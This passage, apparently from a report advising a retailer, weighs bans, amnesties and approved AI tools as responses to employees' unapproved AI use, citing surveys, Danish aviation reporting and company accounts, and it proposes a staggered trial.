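Bans are simple to announce, and they may be necessary where a leak would be serious. The evidence on whether people obey them comes mostly from asking what they would do. Nearly a third of employees in TrustedTech's survey said they would continue to use AI despite a ban, though the rest might well obey it. Help Net Security reports that employees said they would probably turn to personal tools if their organisation restricted access to save money. A ban also discourages people from admitting that they use AI, so reported use may fall faster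 than actual use.

An amnesty lets people disclose unapproved use without punishment. The closest evidence comes from aviation. In 2001, Denmark let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

The Danish result suggests that fear of punishment had prevented most reports. It doesn't show that controllers made fewer mistakes afterwards, and using a forbidden tool, unlike a mistake, is usually deliberate. So for the retailer, an amnesty is mainly a way to find out what people use and why. It should have a closing date and exclude anyone who meant to cause harm. It should also lead to an approved way to do the common tasks, because otherwise employees will have disclosed their methods and still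 have no permitted way to do the work.

Approved alternatives directly address the cause of workarounds, but the evidence for them comes largely from companies that sell them. Vorwerck reports that Nuro considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow, but its engineers hated approving every step. Nuro permitted auto mode as a middle option and still blocks the most dangerous commands outright. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, with standard workflows and records of how people use it. Neither account includes figures on how many people worked around the rules before or after.

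An approved tool also doesn't end unapproved use, as the 88% in Gartner's survey shows. But it may reduce how much sensitive work people do in unapproved tools, which a yes-or-no survey question wouldn't measure.

No published trial compares the three approaches for AI tools, but the retailer could run a small one. It could give the complaint-summary tool to a random half of its customer-service teams a month before the others, and ask everyone the same anonymous questions before and after. It should also count visits to outside chatbots from company computers. If use of personal chatbots falls by the same amount in both groups, the new tool probably isn't the reason.
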